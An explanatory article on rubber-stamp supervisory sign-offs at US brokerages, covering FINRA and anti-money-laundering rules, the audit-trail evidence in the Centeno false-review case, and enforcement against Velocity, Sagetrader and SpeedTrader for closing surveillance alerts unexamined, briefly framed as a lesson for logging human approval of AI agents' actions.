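# When a recorded sign-off does not show real supervision: unreviewed alerts, perfunctory initials and the approval of AI agents' actions

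## What does a supervisory sign-off claim, and what must stand behind it?

A supervisory sign-off is a recorded act, such as initialing a report or clicking a button marked "Reviewed", by which a named person states that they have reviewed something. At brokerages and banks in the United States, software flags trades and payments that might involve misconduct, staff look into them, and a supervisor signs to confirm that they did. Inspectors who arrive months later work largely from these records, and they have repeatedly found sign-offs with no review behind them. People in the industry call these rubber stamps. A more exact term is nominal approval, meaning a sign-off given without the examination it records.

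The same problem now arises outside finance. Companies run AI agents, which are programs built on language models that edit files, send messages or make payments. Many pause for a person's approval before a risky step, and the approval goes into a log much like a brokerage's review record. Financial regulators have decades of experience judging whether such records show real supervision.

### The path of an alert

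An alert is an item that an automated system flags for a person to examine. US bank examiners work from a manual issued by the FFIEC, the council through which federal regulators agree on how to inspect banks. The manual's chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, divides monitoring and reporting into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and watching for activity that continues afterwards.

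The manual also gives examples of rules that set off alerts. One flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, because banks must report cash above $10,000 and people who want to avoid the report stay just below that amount. Another flags small amounts, say $3,000 at a time, that add up to $30,000 within fifteen days. A filter that reacts only to daily totals above $10,000 will miss people who split their deposits, so no reviewer will see them.

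Suppose a brokerage applies a similar rule to incoming transfers. A customer named Hale, who told the firm he was a retired teacher, receives ten transfers of $3,000 in twelve days. The rule "fires", meaning the software creates an alert and puts it in a queue. An analyst, Dana Reyes, picks it up. She should find out who sent the money, whether the account has behaved like this before, what Hale has told the firm about his income, and where the money went next. She then either closes the alert or escalates it. Her decision and the reason she gives for it are the alert's disposition. Her supervisor, Tom Weller, checks her work and signs.

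If the two of them find the transfers suspicious, the firm must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The federal regulation for brokerages, *§ 1023.320 Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), covers transactions of $5,000 or more where the firm "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of several kinds of wrongdoing. It also covers transactions with no apparent lawful purpose for which the firm knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". Because examination is part of the legal test, a firm that has not looked at the facts cannot properly apply it. The firm has 30 calendar days to file from the day it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. It must keep the report and the supporting documents for five years,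 and it may not tell the customer about the report.

An alert that Reyes closes leaves much less documentation. FinCEN (2025), in answers issued jointly with four banking regulators, stated that firms have no duty to document a decision not to file a SAR, and that a short statement is usually enough for firms that choose to. The examination steps in the FFIEC manual still include checking that banks have procedures for documenting such decisions, although the council has marked the chapter for revision in light of those answers. A one-line record of a closed alert is therefore no sign of misconduct. But it makes an investigator's work harder, because the harm from a skipped review occurs among the closed alerts, which have the thinnest files.

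### What the rules require

Two bodies of rules apply to a firm like Reyes's. The general one comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves). FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every member firm to run a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must "establish, maintain, and enforce" written procedures, so a firm that has good procedures but doesn't follow them breaks the rule. The procedures must provide for a registered principal (a supervisor whom the firm has registered with FINRA in that role) to review all the firm's securities transactions, and the review must be "evidenced in writing". The firm must also have a process to identify trades by the firm, its staff and their close family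 that might involve insider trading or manipulation, and it must promptly investigate each one.

"All transactions" is less absolute than it sounds, because a note to the rule lets firms review by risk instead of examining every trade in detail, provided that the system gives them enough information to focus on the most likely violations. Whether a missing review breaks the rule therefore depends heavily on what the firm committed to in its own procedures. If a brokerage lets software close low-risk alerts under a sensible written policy, and records that software closed them, it hasn't claimed that a person reviewed them. Problems arise when it records a person's name instead, because that implies the person did the review.

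The rule is most specific about evidence of review for letters, emails and internal messages. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and whatever the firm did about any significant problem the reviewer found. FINRA adds, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." But if the reviewer finds no problem, the record needs to show only the reviewer, the message and the date. FINRA is stricter about compliance training. Its example of an acceptable on-demand webcast has a personal login, software that tracks the time spent, clicks along the way and a signed statement at the end. The rule gives no such example for the review of a trade.

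The other body of rules concerns money laundering. According to FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial institutions to keep records and file reports on currency transactions and customer relationships. FINRA's *3310. Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Program* applies the Act to brokerages by requiring a written anti-money-laundering (AML) programme, approved by a member of senior management. The rule ties the programme to a result by requiring procedures that can reasonably be expected to "detect and cause the reporting of" suspicious transactions. It also requires independent testing, every year for most firms. Those who perform the work under test, the designated AML officer, and anyone who reports to either may not do the testing. A sign-off by Weller on Reyes's alerts could not count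 as such a test.

These rules are changing. In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the requirement that a principal approve late allocations of bulk orders from investment advisers, citing the "limited utility" of that approval in an automated environment. FINRA evidently accepts that some sign-offs add little even when people give them honestly. The requirement ends on 16 November 2026, according to FINRA's October agenda, which also lists guidance on AI tools and a wider modernisation of the supervision rules. FINRA is still gathering views on both. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) describes a separate proposal of the same month, which would revise how firms review communications with retail customers.

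### Three claims in one signature

Suppose Reyes closes the alert on Hale's account and the firm's system stores one line: "Alert 4417. Reviewed by D. Reyes, 14 March. Closed: activity consistent with customer profile." If only Reyes can use her login, the line proves that she did something to the alert on 14 March, but she could have done any of several quite different things and left the same record.

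She may have closed the alert because she read the file and learned that Hale had sold a boat to a nephew who was paying in instalments. She may have glanced at the title and closed the alert with the usual phrase from a menu. Or she may have read everything and thought the transfers looked wrong, but closed the alert because a manager had told the team to stop escalating customers from that branch.

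A person who signs off claims that they acted, that they examined the material, and that they exercised judgement and could have said no. Reyes acted on all three afternoons. She examined the material on the afternoon of the boat and on the afternoon of the manager's order, but she exercised judgement and could have said no only on the afternoon of the boat. The stored line is identical each time. Weller's signature underneath may not help much either, since he might have read Reyes's line and never opened Hale's account, in which case the two signatures reflect at most one examination.

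Rule 3110 protects the reviewer's freedom to refuse through requirements on the firm's supervisory structure, not on the individual sign-off record. Supervisors must have the authority to carry out their duties. They may not supervise themselves, report to the people they supervise, or have those people determine their pay or continued employment. A firm too small to meet these restrictions must document why, and how it otherwise complies. If a firm plans to have one principal run two or more supervisory offices, it must also consider whether that person has the "capacity and time" to do so.

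In *The Vanishing Supervisor*, a 2015 law review article about the decline of the branch manager, Fanto notes that supervisors generally receive part of their brokers' commissions. FINRA requires procedures to keep such conflicts from compromising supervision, but sharing commissions is ordinary in the business. A branch manager who refuses a lucrative broker's trade therefore gives up some income. A line like the one for alert 4417 would not show whether that influenced the decision.

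### No review, nominal review and false records

When the claims in a sign-off are untrue, or the firm has no sign-off to show, the failure takes one of three forms, each of which breaks different rules and leaves different traces.

*No review* means that nobody has looked. It usually takes the form of a backlog of alerts that are past the firm's own deadline. The record is often accurate and shows a long list of items marked "open". The firm is in breach because it has failed to enforce its written procedures, to investigate promptly or to run an AML programme that can detect anything. The FFIEC manual also has inspectors verify that a bank employs enough people to review its alerts, and it warns against tailoring the volume of alerts solely to the existing staff. Otherwise, a bank could clear its backlog by making the software less sensitive.

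In April 2026, FinCEN proposed adding a similar idea to the AML programme rules for brokerages as well as banks. Its draft separates establishing a programme from maintaining it. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains that a firm that consistently fails to carry out its controls because it lacks resources would have a material failure to maintain its programme, however well designed the programme is. A small or brief backlog might count for less than it does now. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that under a matching Federal Reserve proposal for banks, examiners would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures.

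*Nominal review* means that someone closed the alert or approved the request without examining it, as Reyes did with the drop-down menu. The firm has its written evidence and an empty queue, but it lacks the supervision that the evidence should reflect, so the breach falls under the supervision rule or the AML rule. Catalano writes in *Someone Should Have Done Something!*, an article on supervisors' liability, that a manager with a duty to review is liable if the review is "not done or done improperly". He adds that a bad review normally harms nobody by itself and only withholds a protection. If the manager also wrongly endorses an investment to the customer, that act causes the harm. An approval that releases a payment or a trade seems closer to the endorsement, because the payment or trade would not have happened without it.

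A *false record* states that a review took place when it did not. For example, a supervisor enters "reviewed 3 May" for a report they never opened. The Centeno decision concerns 383 recorded reviews of this kind. Such entries break the supervision rule because the review is missing, and they also fall under the record-keeping rules, which FINRA's *Supervision* identifies as Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 under the Securities Exchange Act and FINRA's own 4510 series. The same page reports a related abuse called accommodation forgery, in which brokers have customers sign blank or incomplete forms, which makes the document unreliable even though the signature is real.

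Clicking "Reviewed" on an unopened item can be described as either nominal review or a false record, and which charge a regulator brings will depend partly on what it can prove. An investigator needs a log of who opened what to show that a report stayed closed. It is much harder to show that someone opened the report but paid no attention to it.

### Settled and litigated findings

Nearly everything the public knows about these failures comes from enforcement documents, which vary in strength as evidence. In most cases the firm settles. In a FINRA settlement, the firm signs a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent (AWC), accepting findings without admitting or denying them, so no witness testifies and no panel weighs the evidence. Fanto describes a 2014 AWC in which the brokerage LPL Financial paid $1 million over a system that often failed to flag unsuitable sales of alternative investments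 because of programming errors and limitations. LPL may have had a good answer to some of these findings, but the settlement meant that no panel had to consider it.

In a litigated case the regulator has to prove its charges, and it can lose. Fanto's other example is Theodore Urban, the chief legal and compliance officer of a brokerage where a high-earning broker was abusing customers' accounts. Urban pressed for tighter control of the broker, and even for his dismissal, but the head of sales resisted. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still charged Urban with failing to stop the misconduct. An administrative law judge found him not at fault in 2010, and the SEC's enforcement staff appealed to the five commissioners. Three recused themselves and the other two split, so the judge's decision stood in 2012. If Urban had settled, the public record would probably show a failure to supervise.

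Settled findings still deserve weight, but some deserve more than others. A firm may accept a harsh description because a hearing would cost more than the fine, so words like "unreasonable" in an AWC reflect negotiation as well as the facts. Counts and dates are more reliable. When an AWC states how many alerts a firm closed on a certain day, the number usually came from the firm's own system, and the firm's lawyers had every reason to correct any error before signing.

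## How did an audit trail show that 383 recorded reviews never took place?

Jose Centeno worked in trading compliance at Canaccord Genuity, a New York brokerage that made markets in thousands of cheap, thinly traded stocks, meaning that it stood ready to buy or sell them at publicly quoted prices. Manipulators target such stocks, so the firm relied on exception reports, which list trades that met a rule for possible misconduct. Centeno had to review five kinds of daily report, look into anything odd and take suspicious trades to the head of trading compliance, who could recommend filing a SAR.

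FINRA's *Hearing Panel Decision* (2024) followed a two-day hearing at which Centeno represented himself. The panel found that between January 2019 and September 2021 he marked 383 reports as reviewed without reviewing them. FINRA had charged him under Rule 2010, its general rule on ethical conduct, with falsifying the records rather than neglecting the reviews. Its lawyers therefore had to show that the reviews had more likely than not never happened, and much of their evidence came from a log of his clicks.

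### What the system logged

Four of the five reports were in eQube, an outside vendor's surveillance platform that many brokerages use. A reviewer logged in with a personal username and password, picked a report by name and date from a drop-down list and clicked to open it. They could flag trades, type comments in a notes field and attach screenshots. When finished, they clicked a button labelled "Reviewed".

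eQube kept an audit trail, an automatic record of who did what in the system, with a date and time for every action and for each log-in and log-out. From those times investigators could work out how long someone had spent on a report. The vendor's chief executive testified that the records were "WORM", short for write once, read many. If a reviewer corrected a mistake, the system added a new entry and left the old one in place. No user could change the trail.

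The log covered only what people did inside eQube, though. Reviewers also had to look up many of the trades in the firm's order management system, and someone who did all the checking there and returned to eQube only to click would leave a very short entry. Centeno did not offer that explanation, and his notes would not have supported it, since he typed only "Reviewed" in the notes field on the wash-sale reports.

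### 46,024 transactions in about five minutes

A wash sale is a trade in which the shares do not really change owner, which makes the stock look more actively traded than it is. Canaccord's daily wash-sale report typically listed more than 1,000 possible wash sales, and sometimes as many as 8,000. The same brokerage could appear on both sides of a legitimate trade if it had matched two unrelated customers, so Centeno would have had to find out who the customers were to tell whether a trade was a wash sale.

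On 6 May 2019 he marked 25 of these reports as reviewed. He spent an average of nine seconds on each of the seven from April, 18 seconds on each of the ten from early March, and eight seconds on each of the eight from late March. The 25 reports held 46,024 transactions, so he got through them in a little over five minutes, at about 150 transactions a second.

The panel allowed one second per transaction as a rough estimate of the minimum feasible time, the least time in which a competent person could do the claimed review. This estimate was very low, since nobody can trace the owners of a stock in a second. At that rate, the 9,208 transactions in the seven April reports would have taken about 153 minutes to review, but Centeno had spent roughly one minute on them. When FINRA's lawyer asked him at the hearing whether he had marked those seven reports without reviewing them, he answered, "Yes,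 right, yes."

He marked another 44 reports on the same day, at an average of 22 seconds each, or about 16 minutes in total. These were "marking-the-open" reports, which list trades made just after the market opens that may be attempts to move a price. They held 16,953 transactions, and Centeno testified that a single one could take 30 seconds to a minute to review. Even at 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would have taken about 141 hours.

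The dates were also suspicious. The reports came out daily, and Centeno knew he had to review them daily. A FINRA investigator, Michael Pierce, counted 3,063 reports assigned to Centeno between 2017 and 2021. He had marked 979 of them on just 60 days, including 45 days in 2019, two in 2020 and three in 2021. Reviewing reports late and in batches is not dishonest in itself, but some of those he closed were more than five months old, and he went through them one after another, often in seconds.

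FINRA's complaint alleged that 384 of the 979 recorded reviews were false, and FINRA dropped one of those before the hearing. The complaint left out, for example, a wash-sale report from 30 January 2019 that Centeno had marked the next day.

The decision contains a mistake in Centeno's favour. It gives the total for the 60 wash-sale reports as 55,340 transactions, but the four rows of its own table (11,810, 46,024, 36,342 and 18,998) add up to 113,174. The printed total leaves out the first two rows. The error carried through to the sanctions, where the panel wrote of "over 85,000 transactions" in all the reports he had falsely marked. With the sum corrected, the four eQube reports alone held more than 144,000. The corrected totals are calculated from the panel's figures and are not findings by the panel. They do not weaken the case, since a larger number would only have counted against Centeno.

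### Where the timings prove less

The wash-sale reports are the easy part of the evidence. The table sets out all five kinds of report, with the corrected wash-sale total.

| Report | Falsely marked | Transactions | Average time per report | Time needed per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash sales | 60 | 113,174 | 8 to 18 seconds | At least 1 second (panel's floor) |
| Marking the open | 72 | 28,528 | 15 to 45 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds (Centeno) |
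| FID4025 (accuracy of trade records) | 53 | 1,717 | 18 to 42 seconds | 1 to 2 minutes (Centeno) |
| FID5023 (best available price) | 61 | 1,017 | 14 seconds to 13 minutes | No estimate |
| Low volume | 137 | No count | No timing data | No estimate |

The FID4025 report usually listed about 30 transactions. On 4 September 2019 Centeno marked 17 of these reports as reviewed, covering 455 transactions, at an average of 42 seconds per report. That is about a second and a half per transaction, so the one-second minimum would not have flagged them. Using timings as evidence therefore requires knowing what the job involves. These reviews look impossible only because Centeno agreed that each transaction could take a minute or two, as he had to check in another system whether the firm had held enough shares before the trade.

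Timing is even weaker evidence for the FID5023 report, which flagged trades at prices outside the best market quotes. A reviewer could sometimes see from the report alone that nothing was materially wrong. In January 2019 Centeno marked 25 of these reports as reviewed, with 170 transactions in total, or about seven per report. Centeno averaged 14 seconds per report, which is fast but not absurd.

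He admitted at the hearing that he had not reviewed even the one batch whose timing looks like genuine work. On 20 September 2021 he marked 27 FID5023 reports, containing 584 transactions, as reviewed, at an average of 13 minutes per report. That is nearly six hours in total, or about 36 seconds per transaction.

The panel did not explain the long times. Centeno had recently learned that his managers wanted to see records of his reviews, so he may have tried to look busy. He may also have left reports open while he did something else, or read some of the trades. He gave evasive answers about these reports until FINRA's lawyers confronted him with an earlier interview, in which he had admitted marking the 2019 ones without review. The finding on the 27 reports therefore rests on his admission, not on the log, and an auditor who had only the timings would probably have passed them.

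### Initials in a shared spreadsheet

The fifth report, Low Volume, flagged trades in thinly traded stocks, which are easier to manipulate. It was in eQube until June 2019, when Canaccord began recording reviews of it in an Excel file called the daily compliance checklist. The file, kept on the compliance group's shared drive, listed about 50 kinds of report by date, and reviewers typed their initials next to a report to mark it as reviewed.

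Around the beginning of September 2021, Centeno's supervisor and the chief compliance officer phoned him to ask about his progress on the Low Volume reports. He said that he had reviewed them "sporadically". The supervisor told him to make sure that the checklist reflected his reviews, because the chief compliance officer wanted to see it. The checklist had no column for that report, so Centeno added one and typed his initials next to 137 randomly picked reports from 2020. He left the rest blank because a full column would have contradicted what he had said on the phone. He testified that he did it to save his job.

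The time stamp in the file's metadata revealed that he had created the entries in September 2021. Without it, the initials would have appeared to date from 2020. eQube, by contrast, records the date of a late click, so any manager who looked at the log in May 2019 could have seen him closing February's reports. The panel held that the spreadsheet entries would have been false even if he had read every report in 2021, because they made it appear that he had monitored the trading as it happened.

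The shared file also allowed Centeno to suggest at the hearing that a colleague could have entered some of his initials. This would have been much harder to claim about a system with personal passwords. The panel found the suggestion farfetched. Centeno had no evidence for it and could not explain why anyone would have done this for him, and in his 2021 interview he had confirmed that he entered the initials himself.

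His suggestion later seemed a little less strange. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Canaccord found that a second compliance employee had falsified records to show that "they or their colleagues" had reviewed certain reports. FinCEN did not say which reports or which colleagues, and Centeno's own admission is still strong evidence against him. But the panel had to settle the question by deciding whether it believed him, whereas for the eQube reports it had a log that tied each click to a login.

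In another FINRA case over allegedly false records, the SEC set aside findings that a North Carolina firm and one of its brokers had fabricated documents to show inspections of four branch offices (FINRA, 2025). FINRA's appeals body dismissed those charges in June 2025.

### An impossible job

Centeno argued that nobody could have done what Canaccord asked of him. He said the firm had handed him the reports when he started, without training him or discussing what to look for. He also had to answer regulators' inquiries and sort out problems with the order systems. He had told the chief compliance officer that the Low Volume report "wasn't really working" and had never heard back.

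The panel reasoned that if the volume was overwhelming, Centeno could not have got through it in seconds, so his evidence made the false entries easier to prove. It added that he should have sought guidance, and that bad management did not justify falsifying records. He could have honestly left the reports unmarked, as he had with about 2,000 others. Anyone who looked at those could see that the reviews were not happening.

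He seems to have been largely right about the workload. FinCEN found that until late 2021 just four employees, all with other duties, had to review more than 100 different reports. The firm had no formal AML training before November 2021. The wash-sale report often ran to more than 50 pages a day, and one employee stopped reviewing it because they did not know what management wanted them to look for. Another employee, whose report on low-priced stocks could reach 50,000 lines a day, filtered it to show only trades of more than a million shares that made up over half of the day's volume in the stock. The employee conceded that the purpose was to "manage" the amount of reading, regardless of what the filter might hide.

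All this had little effect on the panel, which suspended Centeno for 12 months from working with any FINRA member firm and fined him $10,000. FINRA's guidelines for the most similar violation allow a suspension of up to two years, or a bar from the industry, when aggravating factors predominate. The panel gave him some credit for his admissions but held it against him that he had once been a FINRA examiner and knew how much regulators depend on such records. He was also still working in compliance, at another brokerage.

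Centeno cited settled cases in which, he said, no suspension had lasted longer than six months. The panel rejected the comparison, partly because people who settle may get lighter penalties in return, and partly because none of those cases involved someone whose job was oversight. The suspension was to start on 21 October 2024 if the decision became FINRA's final action. Centeno could still appeal, so the order alone does not prove that he served the suspension.

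### The firm and its compliance heads

Canaccord's managers could have consulted the eQube log at any time. FinCEN found that neither the officer responsible for the AML programme nor the head of trading compliance confirmed that staff were completing the reviews. Many of the reports led to no escalations over several years, and neither of them asked why. The firm had an independent AML test every year, as the rules require, but the testers did not notice how staff were using the reports. FINRA's examiners criticised the firm's monitoring in 2013 and again in 2016, and both times Canaccord promised in writing to improve it.

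In June 2025 FINRA suspended the firm's former chief compliance officer and its former head of trading compliance, and fined them a combined $15,000 (Jarvis, 2025, *FINRA Fines Ex-Canaccord Compliance Head Over Monitoring*). Their combined fine was only one and a half times Centeno's. GRIP's *FINRA fines former CCO at BD firm over surveillance lapses* identifies the chief compliance officer as Diane Daly, who was also the firm's AML officer. According to FinCEN, which cites the FINRA settlement, the AML officer knew that FINRA had cautioned the firm in 2014, 2017 and 2018 about matters including timely review and documentation.

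FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA all penalised the firm itself in March 2026. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) reports the longest gap in reviews, with nobody in the firm's market-making business reviewing the Low Volume report for 34 months, from June 2019 to March 2022. All 137 of the reports that Centeno initialled date from that period. The gap began in the same month that Canaccord moved the record of those reviews out of eQube, which may be a coincidence, and continued for six months after the firm dismissed him.

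According to the SEC, Canaccord failed to file about 150 SARs from February 2019 to March 2022. FinCEN, which looked at a longer period, counted at least 160. Not all of these failures came from skipped reviews. In August 2019 the head of trading compliance recommended filing a SAR on Blue Eagle Lithium, a former pet-products company whose shares the SEC had just suspended from trading. He based this on an exception report that he had evidently read, but Canaccord never filed the SAR. The SEC later alleged that a group had manipulated the stock and sold about five million shares for more than $5 million.

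Canaccord admitted the facts in FinCEN's order, which makes them stronger evidence than the findings in an ordinary AWC. In the SEC's order, it admitted only those facts and the SEC's jurisdiction. However, FinCEN's timing is hard to reconcile with the Centeno decision. FinCEN wrote that an employee falsified "nearly 400 documents" in response to formal requests from FINRA, after an examination began to focus on AML in late 2020. It did not name the employee, who appears from the number to be Centeno. If it was him, the panel dated 217 of his 383 entries to 2019, before that examination turned to AML. The panel had the log, so its dates are probably more accurate.

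Press accounts differ on the size of the penalty because the regulators credited payments against each other. FinCEN set it at $80 million, the largest it had ever imposed on a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act. It suspended $5 million on condition that Canaccord review its past trading and file the missing SARs. It also credited the $20 million that the firm had agreed to pay the SEC and another $20 million for FINRA, which left $35 million for the Treasury. Canaccord therefore pays a total of $75 million, or $80 million if it does not meet the condition. BNN Bloomberg's *Canaccord Genuity fined record US$80 million in U.S. over compliance lapses* (2026) gives the $80 million figure. Comsure's *Chief Compliance Officer and Deputy Fined and Suspended* puts the total at more than $120 million, apparently by adding the SEC and FINRA payments to a sum that already included them.

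## How do trading alerts come to be closed in bulk without examination?

Centeno closed his reports one at a time, and a log recorded the time of each click. At other brokerages, surveillance software produces so many alerts that staff close them in bulk, either together or in quick succession, without examining each one. Staff at Velocity Clearing, a New Jersey brokerage, closed almost all of the firm's alerts this way for years.

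In September 2025 Velocity settled with FINRA and twelve stock exchanges for a total of $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. According to Cboe BYX Exchange's *Disciplinary Decision* (2025), one of the parallel settlements, the firm's software generated nearly 150,000 alerts for possible manipulation by customers from December 2019 to June 2023. More than 100,000 concerned cross trades, in which buy and sell orders for the same stock are matched against each other, or spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Staff closed more than 147,000 alerts without looking into the trading or the customer's behaviour over time. They closed about a third on the day the alert opened, and often closed hundreds or thousands in a day. No supervisor checked the alerts afterwards.

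Same-day closure is weak evidence by itself that alerts went unexamined, since FINRA's rules call for prompt investigation and a diligent firm would also close many alerts on the first day. The number of closures per day is stronger evidence. If one person closed 1,000 alerts in an eight-hour day, they had an average of 29 seconds for each, but the decision doesn't give the number of people working on the busiest days. It also doesn't mention a log of which alerts staff had opened, like the one FINRA used against Centeno.

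FINRA didn't need such a log for its case against Velocity. It had to prove that Centeno's records were false, but it alleged only that Velocity's supervisory system was unreasonable, and the lack of a workable way to review alerts was enough to show that.

### The capacity sum

The 43 months to June 2023 contained about 900 trading days, so Velocity's software generated about 167 alerts a day on average. Reviewing a day's alerts at one minute each would have taken less than three hours.

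By that measure, the job looks feasible even for one person. FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay $1M fine for alleged non-compliance*, citing FINRA's settlement, reports that for part of the period a single employee was responsible for the alerts and also spent a lot of time on other work. The firm later hired five more compliance staff.

A minute is very little time to assess a spoofing alert. The reviewer has to check which orders the customer placed and cancelled, what the price did in between, and whether the customer has done the same thing before. At ten minutes each, 167 alerts a day would take about 28 hours, or three and a half people working full time. The single employee could not have done that. The larger team of six might have managed on an average day if they had done little else, but FINRA still found it too small.

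The number of alerts can also understate the work of reviewing them. The lawyer Barrentine, in *Firms Fined for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading*, discusses two sister brokerages that left alerts unreviewed for almost four years. About 1,000 of those alerts covered some 125,000 options trades, or about 125 each.

The table repeats the calculation for three other brokerages that FINRA fined, all discussed below. The daily figures and times are calculated from the published totals, assuming that reviewers worked eight hours a day on nothing but alerts and that Velocity still had six reviewers after July 2023.

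| Firm and period | Alerts per trading day | Reviewers | Time available per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, December 2019 to June 2023 | 167 | 1, later 6 | 3 minutes, later 17 minutes |
| Velocity, from July 2023 | 28,000 to 36,000 | 6 | 5 to 6 seconds |
| Sagetrader, 2018 | 2,000 | 1 from July | 14 seconds |
| TradeStation, 2016 to 2019 | 100 | 2 to 3 | 10 to 14 minutes |
| Regal, August 2017 to January 2019 | 4 to 5 | 2 | More than 3 hours |

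### Why new software made the gap larger

Velocity replaced its surveillance system in July 2023, and the new one generated about 15.2 million alerts. It is unclear from the settlements whether that count ends in early 2025 or runs up to September 2025, so the table gives a range. Spending one minute on each alert would have taken between 58 and 76 people working full time. The firm had about 120 registered staff in total, according to MIAX Pearl's *Letter of Consent* (2025).

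That settlement covers only the period from August 2023, and it still found too few compliance staff, no written guidance and no training. Velocity had replaced the software but changed little else in the process. Software can check every order and raise any number of alerts with almost no extra work, but a person still has to spend time on each alert.

The firm had already had this problem on a smaller scale. For three years it left off its old system's alert for prearranged trading, in which a buyer and seller agree a deal privately before sending their orders to the market. It kept the alert off even after other brokerages had asked about possible prearranged trades by more than 40 of its customers. The firm turned the alert on in December 2022, and by the end of February it had more than 10,000 new alerts, which nobody reviewed.

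None of the settlements explains why the new system raised roughly 170 to 220 times as many alerts per day as the old one. Velocity's business could hardly have grown that much, so most of the increase probably came from how the system defined and counted suspicious events.

New software can also reduce the number of alerts analysts have to review. TradeStation, another brokerage, switched vendors in September 2019. Its old system had generated about 100 alerts a day for two or three analysts who also had other duties. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $700k fine on TradeStation Securities* reports that the new system produced fewer false positives (alerts on innocent trading) and about 50 alerts a day in its first six months.

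Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* treats Velocity's case as mainly a problem of badly configured software. That fits the alert left switched off, and perhaps the 15.2 million, but it doesn't explain why staff closed 98% of the earlier alerts without investigating. The Cboe decision attributes those closures to the volume of alerts, too few staff, and a lack of written guidance and training.

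According to the findings on the new system, Velocity closed "nearly all" of the 15.2 million alerts without investigation, yet more than 5.2 million, about a third, "remained unreviewed" in early 2025. Either the firm closed most of those later, still without examining them, or the 5.2 million include alerts it had already closed. If it closed them later, the queue in early 2025 accurately recorded which alerts nobody had reviewed, and closing them made that record less accurate.

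The $1 million fine was small compared with the cost of the reviews that were not done. Spending one minute on each of the 15.2 million alerts would take about 253,000 hours, so the fine comes to about $4 for each hour of skipped review. Reviewing every alert by hand would not be sensible, but a firm that considered only the fine would have had little reason to hire reviewers. The settlement also requires Velocity to pay an independent consultant and adopt the consultant's recommendations, or an alternative the consultant accepts, which may well cost more than the fine.

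### Instructions that left reviewers to guess

Velocity's written procedures required staff to watch for fraud but included no guidance on how to judge an alert or a customer's explanation of it, how to record the outcome, or when to pass an alert to a principal. Two smaller firms' procedures had similar gaps.

Sagetrader was a San Francisco brokerage with eight registered staff, whose customers were trading firms with hundreds or thousands of day traders. Orders through the firm rose from 67 million in 2015 to more than 200 million in 2017, and by 2018 its software generated more than 500,000 alerts a year. According to Nasdaq's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent* (2022), one reviewer handled about 73% of the alerts in the year to June 2018 and all of them after that. He did not have enough experience or training in spotting manipulation when the firm hired him, and he could close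 alerts without oversight by a principal.

Sagetrader's procedures required reviewers to ask customers about alerts "of concern", close those that did not "appear to be egregious", and escalate "significant" ones to a committee, but did not define any of these terms. With about 14 seconds per alert, the reviewer had good reason to close alerts, because escalating would have taken longer and he had no written standard to justify it.

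The firm also failed to look at the alerts in aggregate. Three customers produced about two thirds of them from June 2017 onwards. One, which Sagetrader had labelled "high risk", produced more than 128,000 in under a year. That label was supposed to bring "enhanced" surveillance, but the firm had no procedure for it and did none. It reviewed each trader's alerts separately and cut off some traders, but had no system for totalling the alerts by customer. A reviewer could therefore have had a plausible reason for closing each alert and still missed that one customer was behind tens of thousands of them.

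Sagetrader did not routinely document its reviews, so its records do not show how many alerts the reviewer examined. It paid $775,000. FX News Group's *FINRA fines SageTrader for AML program implementation deficiencies* reports that the firm's anti-money-laundering (AML) programme also relied on alerts from its surveillance software and sent them all to one compliance officer. If an alert was closed carelessly, it could be that nobody considered filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) either.

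The exchange IEX found, in a settlement with SpeedRoute, that manual reviews by one person were unreasonable for a brokerage that routed about 10 million orders a day. SpeedRoute said it had also used alerts and surveillance reports, but it couldn't produce evidence of those reviews. FINRA's supervision rule requires written evidence that transactions were reviewed, so a firm that did the reviews but kept no record would still not meet that requirement.

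SpeedTrader's trouble started with its software's settings. FX News Group's *SpeedTrader fined for failing to reasonably supervise for potentially manipulative trading* reports that the firm, which gave about 570 customers direct access to the market, used the vendor's default settings from November 2017 to January 2020 without ever checking whether they worked as intended or suited its customers, many of whom were day traders.

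SpeedTrader also gave each account only one trader number, even if several people traded through it. In June 2018, a foreign brokerage with many traders entered 11 buy and sell orders in one stock within minutes, which set off 42 alerts for possible wash trades. A reviewer had to know whether the same person had been on both sides to judge the alerts. SpeedTrader's data didn't include that information, so more staff would not have helped with them.

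SpeedTrader's procedures said only that each alert should be reviewed "independently", without defining the word. A reviewer who took it to mean one alert at a time would have been less likely to notice important patterns across alerts. One customer set off repeated alerts and ignored the firm's questions for months, but the firm did not restrict the account.

SpeedTrader's staff did leave notes, and investigators used the wording as evidence. Staff often closed alerts for spoofing, and for layering (a form of spoofing with orders at several prices), with the comment that the stock was "volatile" or had a "low float", meaning few shares available to trade. Neither fact rules out manipulation. A low float makes a price easier to move, so if anything the comment was a reason to keep looking. Repeated wording alone would have been weaker evidence, because similar alerts can have the same legitimate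 explanation.

FINRA's *Notice Pursuant to Rule 19h-1 Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2025) reports that FINRA and three exchanges fined SpeedTrader a combined $165,000. It states that the firm has improved its technology and procedures since November 2020, but an examination that ended in January 2023 again found problems with how the firm monitored for suspicious activity.

### Too few alerts to blame the volume

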